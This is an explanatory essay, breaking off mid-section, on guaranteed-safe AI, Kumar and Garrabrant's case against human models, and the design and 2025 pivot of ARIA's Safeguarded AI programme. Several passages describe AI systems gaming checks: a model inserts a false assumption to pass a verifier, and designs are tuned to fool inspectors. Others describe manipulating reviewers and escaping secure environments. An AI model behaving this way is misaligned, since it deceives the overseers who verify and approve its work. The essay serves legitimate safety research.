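# Where guaranteed-safe AI programmes place human models

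## What are guaranteed-safe AI programmes, and what is a human model?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that produce a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects, such as a proof that the system will keep within a stated limit or an upper bound on the probability that it won't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and brought together several research agendas that had developed separately. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds the best-known programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI. In designs like this one, people state what they want in a formal specification, and a machine searches for plans that provably meet it.

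That arrangement is relevant to an older dispute in AI safety over whether a very capable AI system should contain detailed information about how people think and what they approve of. Researchers call this information a human model, and some would prefer to build such systems without one.

The case for guarantees begins with the limits of testing. Testing can find examples of dangerous behaviour, but finding none does not show that none exists. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Clean results also don't carry over to changed conditions. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used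 to them. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### The world model, the specification and the verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Definition 3.1) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. The specification states, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification in that world model.

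The definition also sets a requirement for each component. The specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier has to produce a quantitative result, such as a proof or a probability bound. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if feasible by including more possibilities than will actually occur.

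"World model" now has a more common meaning. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* uses the term for systems that predict how an environment may change when someone acts in it, and that can generate such environments for a user to move around in. Dalrymple and colleagues would count a trained simulator of this kind as a world model, but a poor one. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked, placing trained black-box simulators at 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited at 3, and models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics at 4.

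A simple water tank example shows how the parts work. Sofronie-Stokkermans (2019), in *Parametric Systems*, analyses a controller that must never let the tank overflow. A fixed amount of water flows in at every time step, and the controller reads the water level once per step. If the level is above an alarm mark, the controller opens a valve and a fixed amount drains out; otherwise the valve stays shut.

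Suppose the overflow level is 100 units and the alarm level is 80, with 10 units flowing in per step and 20 draining out when the valve is open. L is the current level and L′ is the level one step later. The world model is L′ = L + 10 when the valve is shut and L′ = L + 10 − 20 when it is open. The specification is that L ≤ 100 at all times. The controller's rule, "open above 80", is what has to be verified.

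If the tank starts at or below 100, it can overflow only if some single step carries it from an acceptable level to an unacceptable one. There are two ways that might happen:

- valve open: 80 < L ≤ 100, L′ = L − 10, and L′ > 100;
- valve shut: L ≤ 80, L′ = L + 10, and L′ > 100.

Neither has a solution, since L′ is at most 90 in both cases. So no step breaks the limit, and the tank never overflows. Logicians call this kind of property an inductive invariant because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. If variables replace the numbers, the same two formulas give the exact conditions for safety. The inflow must not exceed the outflow, or a full tank would spill even with its valve open. The inflow must also not exceed the gap between the alarm mark and the overflow level, or a tank at the alarm mark would spill before the valve could open.

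Dalrymple and colleagues give the general form in an appendix. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ assigns every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ is a guaranteed-safe system if V(π, m) falls in a range that people have declared permissible. For the tank, ψ could be the probability that the level never passes 100, and the only permissible value might be 1.

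Because m returns a set, an engineer who cannot predict the rain can let the inflow be anything from 0 to 20 at each step, without assigning probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The verifier must then show that the tank is safe for every possibility, which it is, since both conditions still hold. The specification also differs from a score that a system tries to push ever higher, because a policy can satisfy it completely and then gain nothing from optimising against it further.

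Finally, the definition does not restrict where π comes from. A valve rule written by an engineer has the same standing as one produced by an opaque neural network if the verifier passes both.

### Why a certificate is easier to check than to find

Finding a policy and a proof may take an enormous search, perhaps by an AI system that nobody has reason to trust. The approach depends on people not having to trust this system, called the solver. The solver returns its answer with a certificate, which is evidence for the guarantee in a form that a small, trusted program can check.

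For the tank with its valve shut, the certificate could be an instruction to add up the three constraints. L ≤ 80 and L′ = L + 10 give L′ ≤ 90, which contradicts L′ > 100. The checker only has to add, because somebody has already worked out which constraints to combine. That saves no effort with three constraints, but with many thousands, choosing which to combine is nearly all of the work.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example from pure logic. Take two yes-or-no variables, x and y, and four conditions that cannot all hold: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". If x is false, "x or y" forces y to be true, and "x or not y" fails. So x must be true, but then "not x or y" forces y to be true, and "not x or not y" fails. The certificate consists of these two steps, each with a list of the earlier lines it uses. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations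 to rule out, and a solver may have to search for a long time to find a chain of steps that rules them all out. The checker doesn't have to search, because it only follows the listed steps.

Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the user has to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the algorithm that produced the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would need to understand those lines, but not the AI system or the proof.

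Philipp found five solvers, including the widely used z3, that sometimes return "no solution" when a solution exists. He also found faults in three proof checkers, which is why his own checkers come with proofs of their correctness. He cites an AI model that learned to pass a program verifier by inserting a false assumption, from which anything follows.

Checking is not always much easier than finding, though. Checking a certificate takes little time relative to its length, but some certificates are enormous. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) considers a checker whose running time may grow only polynomially with the size of the original formula. Such a checker cannot in general read, or even fetch, the whole certificate unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most theorists believe they are not.

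### What the guarantee is relative to

If a storm raises the inflow to 25, a tank at 80 with its valve shut reaches 105 in one step and floods the room. The proof is still correct for a tank whose inflow is 10, or at most 20, but the real tank no longer meets that condition. In a version Sofronie-Stokkermans works through, the inflow varies over time and both safety conditions have to hold at every moment. Whether they do depends on the weather and the pipes, so it can't be settled by proof.

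Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and they offer a simple way to account for doubt about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps of the model. Then the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. Over a thousand steps, it is about 90% if the error rate is one in ten thousand, and about 37% if the error rate is one in a thousand. They therefore advise operators to monitor the running system for signs that the world model has failed, and to keep a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. Operators can also deploy the system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing.

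The specification is just as open to error. If someone enters 110 as the overflow level of a tank that holds 100, the verifier will certify a controller that lets the tank spill. Philipp's system locks each specification after review so that the AI agents working to it cannot weaken it unnoticed, but he acknowledges that people can lock in a wrong specification.

One objection is that the world is too complicated for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. That seems right, and it is an advantage over leaving assumptions buried in training data, but the written assumptions may still be false. An engineer can check a model of a tank by measuring the pipe, but models for the systems that worry people most do not exist yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety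 Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities and describes such world models as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents learned, verifiable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents.

### Human models

The tank contains no people, and neither formula describes the person who chose the number 100, presumably because they wanted to avoid floods.

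Because people's values are hard to write down, much of AI safety research has instead tried to have AI systems learn them from what people say they want, how they behave, or what they approve. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call the resulting models "human models". (Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.) They define a human model as one grounded in expressions of human values or in the processes that generate those expressions. They also include models that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour, even where nobody set out to capture preferences. The term therefore covers any representation in an AI system of how people think, behave, judge or approve.

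Their argument depends on a distinction between what people actually want, on reflection, and the procedures by which they judge whether they have got it. Examples of such procedures include approval and a judgement of "it looks good to me" from someone with limited information and little time. Success would mean satisfying people's actual preferences, but a human model captures the judging. Their example is a highly accurate machine-learned model of whether people would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. A system that optimises hard against that model may find outcomes that people would say yes to but would not want if they understood them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

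For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers collected 60,000 comparisons from paid labelers and trained a language model to write summaries that the labelers would prefer. The model learned to copy sentences from the source text. On news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The labelers preferred copied sentences even to the human summaries, because they wanted to work fast and copying was a quick thing to look for. The researchers disagreed with them, since they thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. Copying did help with accuracy. Of the 30 summaries the researchers checked, 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before this training. But the model had learned to satisfy the labelers' way of judging summaries, which left out part of what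 the researchers wanted.

### Why Kumar and Garrabrant would avoid them

Their main worry is about audits, which they illustrate with a city's mass transit. Engineers have built a powerful AI system and want it to design the network. They are fairly but not completely sure it is safe, so they run it in isolation on invented city data, and then on stranger invented data. The system produces sensible-looking designs, with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the engineers now use it for the real city?

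Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may look good because the system has, in effect, fitted it to their judgement. In an invented example, half of all candidate designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system draws on information about the inspectors so that 90% of its bad designs are also approved, only half of the approved designs are good. That is the same share as before inspection, so the city learns nothing from inspecting them.

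The two authors express this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the human judgement meant to check it. They compare this to a student who revises from past papers, whose marks become weaker evidence of whether the student knows the subject as they improve.

Leaving out the human model does not fully solve this problem. Engineers who reject bad-looking designs, adjust the system and try again are also unintentionally selecting for systems that fool them. But that pressure acts only once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against it constantly. This is the most persuasive of their arguments because it assumes no malice or exotic failure, only a gap between designs that are good and designs that look good. Nobody had measured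 the size of that gap for transit networks.

Developers with a sound theory of safe AI may still introduce bugs when they implement it, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that the resulting misbehaviour had nothing to do with human preferences. Their toy example is a plus sign that should have been a minus. This mistake would leave puzzles unsolved in a puzzle-solving system, but if the system contained an accurate model of what people want, it would produce the outcomes they want least.

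Seven months later, OpenAI reported almost exactly that. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward for a text-writing model and a penalty that kept its output close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent while the goal reversed. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep, so training finished before anyone noticed. The harm was trivial, but the incident shows the mechanism they had described. The ratings held information about what people found worst, and the bug caused training to reward it.

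Manipulation is a related worry. A system can hide its activity, break out of a secure environment or talk people into things far more easily if it has a good psychological model of them, because it can infer what they will overlook and how they will react. The authors argue that, in the space of possible designs, a system that models people accurately is close to one that uses the model to manipulate them, and a small error may be enough to turn the first into the second.

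If a system cares about satisfying what people want, outsiders may also gain by threatening to prevent that. Poor security would leave the system open to this pressure even if its values were accurate.

The last two reasons are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes a person matter morally, in which case running it carelessly could mistreat someone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them may contain parts that pursue goals too, possibly goals that nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise the chance of such unexpected agents only slightly. Unlike the other reasons, both assume that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

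They did not present these arguments as decisive, but they wanted more practical engineering on safe AI that works without human models. Their examples of existing work that did not rely on human models included AI systems built to clear formal specifications, and guaranteed-safe AI seems to fit that description.

A transit network could be set up like the tank. People agree on limits for waiting times, crowding and cost, and someone writes these preferences into the specification as formulas. A solver receives the formulas and a formal model of trains, tracks and passengers. Working from these alone, it returns a design with a certificate. This setup may remove the human model, move it or hide it. If the human model is gone, the search has no information about anyone's approval to exploit. But it may have moved into the process that helped people write the limits, or into the part of the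 world model that describes how passengers behave. Or it may be hidden in formulas that contain information about the people who chose them, or in a solver that had learned a great deal about people before anyone gave it a formal problem.

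## Who does what in the UK's Safeguarded AI design?

David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, writes online as davidad. His 2022 post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed an AI system built from separate parts, only some of which would deal with people. Safeguarded AI grew out of that proposal. He now says the thesis he wrote for ARIA's programme has made the post largely outdated, but he still regards Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The post names each part's job.

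### The Open Agency Architecture

The plan has three stages. First, AI systems learn a world model from scientific data and help people state which outcomes they want. A planner then uses the world model and the stated outcomes to search for a policy. Finally, the policy acts in real time. davidad argued that a system with separate parts need not be weaker than one large network that does everything. As an example, he pointed to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, and guessed that it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

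People take part mostly in the opening stage. An agenda-setting system would help their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers would write descriptive models of the world, and people would review them, much as programmers check one another's code changes before accepting them. Other services, called elicitors, would help people state their preferences in the world model's formal language. For the transit network, a modeller might propose a formula for how many passengers reach each platform per minute. An elicitor might help a commuter turn "I don't want to be left standing there" into a limit on the probability of waiting more than ten minutes.

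A version-control system, software that stores every change to a document, would record who has reviewed each piece of the world model, where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Preferences would have a separate, similar system because they depend on the model. For example, if the modellers split "waiting" into time on the platform and time in a stalled train, every limit on waiting would need to be reviewed.

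davidad also wanted some of these services to look for trouble. Some modellers would generate courses of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. Some elicitors would generate courses of events that satisfy every stated wish but that people would strongly disapprove of. An AI system can do this well only if it can predict surprise and disapproval, so it needs a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. The architecture therefore does not do without human models. It uses them to find faults in a specification before people accept it, and it keeps them away from the planner.

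People have to understand whatever machines learn about the world before the planner can use it. The design therefore assumes that machines can learn a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that a group of people can fully understand. davidad called this assumption the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. The group would understand the model as scientists understand existing science, where somebody understands each part of physics and biology even though no single scientist understands it all. He admitted that MuZero's training does nothing to make its model readable, which makes this hypothesis more speculative than the three-way split. He still thought it far more plausible than training one opaque network and extracting its knowledge afterwards.

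The restriction matters because the planner gets all its information from the formal world model. The planner cannot use a fact about the reviewers to win their approval unless someone has written that fact into the model.

The planner learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) inside the world model, and people do not talk to it. It searches for policies that perform well under different weightings of people's formal preferences, while a verified simulator tests it against bad sequences of events that the model allows.

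A bargaining solver then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects one. Suppose there are three candidate transit networks. Network A is worth 8 to commuters and 2 to residents who live beside the tracks, network B is worth 5 to each group, and network C is worth 4 to each. The solver can discard C because both groups prefer B. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither group can do better without the other doing worse, so the solver needs another rule to choose between them. A standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two groups' gains over having no deal and picks the option with the highest product. If no deal is worth 0 to everyone, the product is 16 for A and 25 for B, so the solver picks B. davidad asked for a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution but did not specify which rule to use.

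Those numbers are arguably a small human model, since they come from what people said they value. But they cover only what each group wants from a network, not which presentation would get a tired committee member to vote yes.

People again have a role at the review step, where they receive reports on the proposed policy and on what will happen without it. They then decide whether to deploy the policy by something like a weighted majority vote. This resembles the inspection of transit designs that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, except that the planner had no information about the inspectors. The reports are a weaker point, because whoever or whatever writes them does interact with the voters.

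In the discussion under his post, davidad argued against skipping the formulas and having people judge plans directly, because people's informal judgements are buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He wanted a formal property that would limit some of the most important bad outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, much as laws do, without trying to capture everything people value. He expected AI assistants to help people read the formulas, but warned that reading a language model's explanation of a formula cannot replace understanding the formula, because such explanations are often untrue.

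One commenter thought the search would be dangerous because anything that could find the right policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem, finding whatever the theorem didn't exclude. Keeping information about reviewers from the planner doesn't solve this problem. If an engineer types 110 instead of 100 for a tank's overflow level, a planner that knows nothing about the engineer will still use the extra 10 units if that helps it meet its other goals.

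### The 2024 workflow

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, turned the architecture into a research plan. Its central idea is a gatekeeper, an AI system whose job is to understand what an autonomous AI agent would do in the real world and to keep that agent within agreed limits. A diagram in the thesis shows the process from training to deployment, in which every AI component begins as a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available.

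Developers fine-tune some copies (train them further for a particular job) to hold conversations. One copy discusses risks and benefits with people who are deliberating collectively, and it proposes changes to the specification. Another talks with groups of trusted experts and proposes changes to the mathematical model. Other copies propose changes to the same model after reading scientific papers or data, so their only human input is what people have written or measured.

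People audit and review every one of these proposals in a version-control system. The result is a full safety specification, which includes a family of conditions, labelled I, that the system might face once deployed. Dalrymple's example of a specification is a formula that compares what happens with the AI controller to what would have happened if it had done nothing. The probability that somebody comes to harm in the first case but not in the second must be below one in ten thousand. People appear in this formula only as possible victims, and it contains nothing about whether they would approve.

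The remaining steps run without human input. A training process similar to reinforcement learning turns another copy of the frontier model into the autonomous system that people want to deploy. A proof-search system looks for a proof that this system meets the specification. If the verifier finds a case in which it doesn't, that case can be added to the training examples. Once the search succeeds, it sends a certificate to a formally verified proof checker. The certificate must establish that, for every condition C in I, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p%, where p is a limit chosen by people.

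In the diagram, deployment follows directly from a valid proof. But in the text of the thesis, under the heading "sociotechnical gate", Dalrymple has diverse groups of stakeholders decide whether each new deployment, release or publication should go ahead. As in the 2022 plan, people deliberate at the start and decide at the end, but take no part in the search in between.

### The cap on AI that talks to people

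The copies are allowed different levels of capability, which the diagram labels "scale limited to roughly human-level" and "potentially strongly superhuman". The human-level limit fits the models that talk with people. In the text, Dalrymple has "(near-)human-level" systems, which he also calls copilots, draft world models and specifications under the supervision of human experts, but he sets no such limit for proof search.

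The cap protects people when they have to rely on their own judgement. Someone reviewing a proposed change to a specification reads text that an AI system wrote, perhaps along with its arguments for the change. If the system were far more capable than the reviewer, it might leave something out without the reviewer ever noticing, or make an argument the reviewer couldn't answer. If the system is at roughly human level, the reviewer is in about the same position as a programmer checking a colleague's code.

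A strongly superhuman system submits its work to a program that applies fixed rules, so being persuasive would not help the system get its work accepted.

This is a sensible way to divide the risk, but it does not remove human models from the superhuman side. The proof-search system and the system to be deployed both start as copies of a frontier model, which has learned from enormous amounts of human writing. In the 2022 plan, the planner got all its information from the formal world model. The 2024 plan still sets a formal task, but the solver already has whatever its pretraining taught it about people. The narrow channel between solver and checker is what protects the reviewers.

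People also see some of what the powerful AI produces, because the thesis includes interfaces through which they review proven guarantees and sample courses of events. Limiting a system's scale does not necessarily limit its influence to the same degree. A roughly human-level system could argue as well as a very good human lawyer, and in many conversations at once. How far it could sway the people who approve its drafts is a separate question.

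Dalrymple later revised the thesis, and two of the changes affect how the programme involves people. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asked for models that translate human language into a formal language "and vice versa". A reviewer who cannot read the formulas might then depend on a machine to explain them, which is the reliance he had warned about in 2022. He also moved the work on collective decisions out of the machine-learning area, where he expected a single institution to do everything in a secure environment, and planned for two to four social science teams to do it in the open.

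Most of the early contact with people involved no specialised AI. Application teams were to gather requirements and draft models and specifications by hand while others built the tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the number of these teams at nine. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of what they described, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. For later stages, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice advertised £14.2 million for software and interfaces, including AI assistants to help people write and review world models and specifications.

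### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work: the models that draft specifications, the proof search, and the training of systems that could pass verification. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but never made the main award.

Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview dated 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not select any team. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple gave rapid progress as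 the reason and didn't mention any failed attempt to build the workflow. It is harder to judge what the decision suggests about whether the workflow is feasible.

A 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, cited by ARIA, gives some support to his expectation about proof search. General-purpose language models had to write verified programs from the specifications alone, and they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These models can therefore already do much of the solver's job, at least for software. The benchmark starts from finished specifications, so it doesn't test how well the same models would help people write them.

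ARIA then shifted the programme's applications from physical systems, such as energy networks, to cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones run to their scheduled end. The original aim was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said it changed focus because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

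Dalrymple then became technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme as its technical specialist since before it began, became programme director. She set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, published in May 2026. By then ARIA had decided to put the £18 million into tools for modelling and verification, a shift that began while Dalrymple was still director. The new plan no longer includes Dalrymple's aim of helping to build an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann considers such a consensus less likely to come in time, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

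The technical area (TA) labels also changed. TA2 meant machine learning in 2024 and means applications in 2026.

| Work | Label in early 2024 | Label in May 2026 | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages for models, specifications and proofs | TA1.1 | TA1.1 | Indirect: people must be able to read them |
| Database, version control and proof checker | TA1.2 | TA1.2 | Indirect: it stores what people review |
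| Interfaces for writing and auditing | TA1.3 | TA1.3 | Direct |
| Collective decisions about acceptable risk | TA2.4 | TA1.4 | Direct |
| AI that drafts models and specifications | TA2.1 | No area of its own | Direct |
| AI that searches for proofs | TA2.2 | No area of its own | None |
| Training of the system to be deployed | TA2.3 | No area of its own | None |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 | Direct: users and experts in the field |

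ARIA expects general-purpose models from AI companies to do the three jobs that have no area of their own, so the same commercial model may both draft a specification with a stakeholder and search for the proof.

### What people must check in the 2026 version

Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, because a checker can confirm a proof but not what the proof takes as given. She says these are what people need to understand and audit carefully.

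Much of the interface work in her plan serves that purpose. Some tools would help stakeholders put their goals into words, including goals that rest on tacit knowledge or that several parties each understand only in part. Others would help auditors by raising edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, much like the fault-finding modellers and elicitors of 2022. Run-time monitors would check whether incoming observations still match the mathematical model. If this works, a small human team could steer and audit a much larger number of AI agents.

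Such a team cannot look at everything, so Ammann also wants tools that direct its attention where it is most needed. The team would rely heavily on these tools, because an assistant that predicts which decisions people ought to see also determines which ones they won't. The assistant needs some model of what people already understand and what they care about.

Ammann's approach assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anyone having to trust them blindly. But she does not claim that proofs make the AI's character irrelevant. She lists as an open question how much help people can get from these systems, since that "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". She also leaves open whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

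ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals published the same month, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The apparent contradiction with her view disappears if the statement applies to proof search, where a sound checker rejects false proofs. No comparable checker exists for the conversation in which a person and an AI system work out what the person wants. An unreliable model could leave out a relevant danger there, and every later proof would be correct but would not cover that danger. The call warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of possible attacks may omit real ones. ARIA therefore pays for an independent red team to try to break each verified system and report how it did so.

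### Does the cap survive?

The 2026 thesis contains no human-level cap on the AI that talks to people, but Ammann doesn't argue against the cap or announce its removal. With the machine-learning area gone, it is unclear who within the programme would impose one. Under the 2024 plan, an institution would take a frontier model, make several versions and decide how capable each should be, whereas under the 2026 plan people use models that companies have already built. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity money, Ammann (2026) tells teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". She also writes in the thesis that AI systems can already code at superhuman levels in narrow settings.

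Nobody tested the cap, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone could build the capped models. The cap would also protect people less now than it might have in 2024, because a stakeholder who uses a deliberately limited assistant in an official session can go home and ask a stronger commercial model about the draft. Even so, it was the only part of the design that limited the AI on the human side of the division. The 2026 plan relies on giving people better auditing tools, some of which will presumably run on the same models whose work they help to audit.

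ARIA has since announced eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals limits the work to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. The division between people and proofs is unusually clean in this field because a program's possible behaviours are bounded and can in principle be described completely. A proof can therefore rule out a whole class of attacks without any account of how people behave.

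That definition leaves out social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into helping. For example, a proof that a firewall works as specified does not cover an employee who gives a caller the password. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers, against which ARIA recommends that organisations use several layers of defence.

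## Do control engineers and operations researchers already divide the work this way?

They largely do. For more than sixty years, engineers have written down an objective, given it to a computer together with equations for the thing they want to control, and let the computer work out what to do. The computer gets no information about the engineers beyond what the objective contains. Control engineers work this way when they design autopilots and other devices that steer physical systems. Operations researchers also work this way when they use mathematical models to help organisations make decisions, such as which power stations to run tonight. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) traces operations research to Britain's preparations for war in the late 1930s. But people in both fields have seldom got an objective right first time, and they have spent much of their effort revising it.

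### Choosing the weights of a controller

The textbook case in control engineering is the linear-quadratic regulator. Rudolf Kalman published the theory behind it in 1960, the same year as the filter that bears his name, as the historical article *Kalman 1960* describes. It applies to systems with linear equations, in which twice the push has twice the effect. The designer lists how far each quantity is from its target (x) and how strongly the controller is acting (u). The best controller is the one that minimises a total cost:

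J = x(T)ᵀ S x(T) + ∫₀ᵀ (xᵀ Q x + uᵀ R u) dt

Q, R and S are tables of weights. Q sets the penalty for being off target along the way, R the penalty for using the controls, and S the penalty for still being off target at the final time T. Once the designer has chosen them, a computer can solve for the best controller without further help. In that controller, each control action is always a weighted sum of the current deviations.

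If the earlier water tank has a pump that can fill or drain it, then dx/dt = u, where x is the number of units above the target level and u is the rate of flow into the tank. If the pump runs indefinitely, the rule that minimizes ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt is u = −√(q/r) · x. With q = r = 1, the pump drains one unit per minute for every unit of excess, and 63% of the excess is gone after a minute. If the designer raises q to 9, the pump drains the tank three times as fast for the same excess, and 95% is gone after a minute.

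Whether q should be 1 or 9 depends on how much somebody minds a wrong level compared with wear on the pump, so measuring the tank will not settle it. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, describes how designers chose such weights. They tried some, looked at how the resulting controller behaved, and changed the weights until they judged the behaviour good. Two engineers quoted in the report acknowledged this: "The real criterion of performance is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure." Obermayer and Muckler concluded that the choice of objective was arbitrary and subjective, and they doubted that finding the exact best controller for it deserved much effort.

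So the formula never held everything the engineer wanted, and the engineer added the rest by repeatedly correcting the design. This closely resembles the rounds of debugging that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, in which people keep whatever looks good to them. The risk of accepting a controller that only looks good is much smaller here, because the engineer adjusts a handful of weights, each choice produces a short rule, and a colleague can try that rule on a real tank.

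### Working backwards from behaviour

In 1964 Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find what objective, if any, a given controller is optimal for. In the tank example, someone who sees the pump follow u = −3x can infer only that q is nine times r, because q = 9 and r = 1 produce the same rule as q = 18 and r = 2.

The question is trivial unless the analyst restricts the possible objectives, because otherwise every controller, even an unstable one that makes the tank overflow, is optimal for some objective. Kalman therefore considered only quadratic cost functions and linear systems with one control in which every relevant quantity can be measured. Under these and a few technical conditions, he showed that a controller is optimal for some such cost function exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

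The result depends heavily on those restrictions. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) also allowed the cost to include terms that multiply a deviation by a control action. Every linear controller that reacts only to the current state is then optimal for some cost. An analyst's conclusions about an objective therefore depend on which objectives the analyst considered, as well as on the behaviour.

Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the method to people. Aviation researchers had studied manual steering by seating someone at a display that shows an error and handing them a stick that can cancel it. In 1957 Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel summarised the person's response in one formula:

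stick movement ÷ displayed error = K e^(−τs) (1 + T_L s) / ((1 + T_N s)(1 + T_I s))

K is how strongly the pilot reacts, and τ is the reaction delay. The three T terms describe how far the pilot anticipates the error and how much the response lags behind it. The variable s lets engineers treat differential equations as algebra. An engineer can combine this formula with the aircraft's equations and analyse pilot and aircraft as a single system.

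McRuer and Krendel thought pilots optimise something, but admitted they would struggle to specify what. Obermayer and Muckler tried to calculate it. In the simplest case, the implied weight on error is k(k + 2a), where k and a are rates from the fitted formula and the weight on control is 1. (For the tank, a is zero and k is 3, which gives 9 as before.) In tests of one tracking task with different input signals, the implied weight ranged from about 7 to 507. Harder tasks produced some negative weights, which, taken literally, would mean the pilot wanted bigger errors.

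The two researchers were more inclined to suspect the method than the pilots. The fitted formulas left out some quantities that pilots may have responded to, and a person who minimises the absolute error can look irrational to a method that assumes people minimise squared error. They also had only one subject for most conditions, and called the data inconclusive. They describe a 1960 study by Leonard, which found that trained people often come close to minimising the average squared error. The exception was aileron control of the F-80 jet, where the subjects steered loosely because they were concentrating on pitch, so someone who looked only at the ailerons would have misjudged what they were trying to do.

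In 1970, David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison predicted a well-trained pilot's behaviour by assuming that the pilot acts like an optimal regulator with a reaction delay and noisy perception.

These are all human models in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense, since they imitate human behaviour. But they describe only how a pilot moves the control stick. McRuer and Krendel's formula contains nothing about what would persuade a pilot or an aviation authority to accept an aircraft.

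### A simple controller behind a complex one

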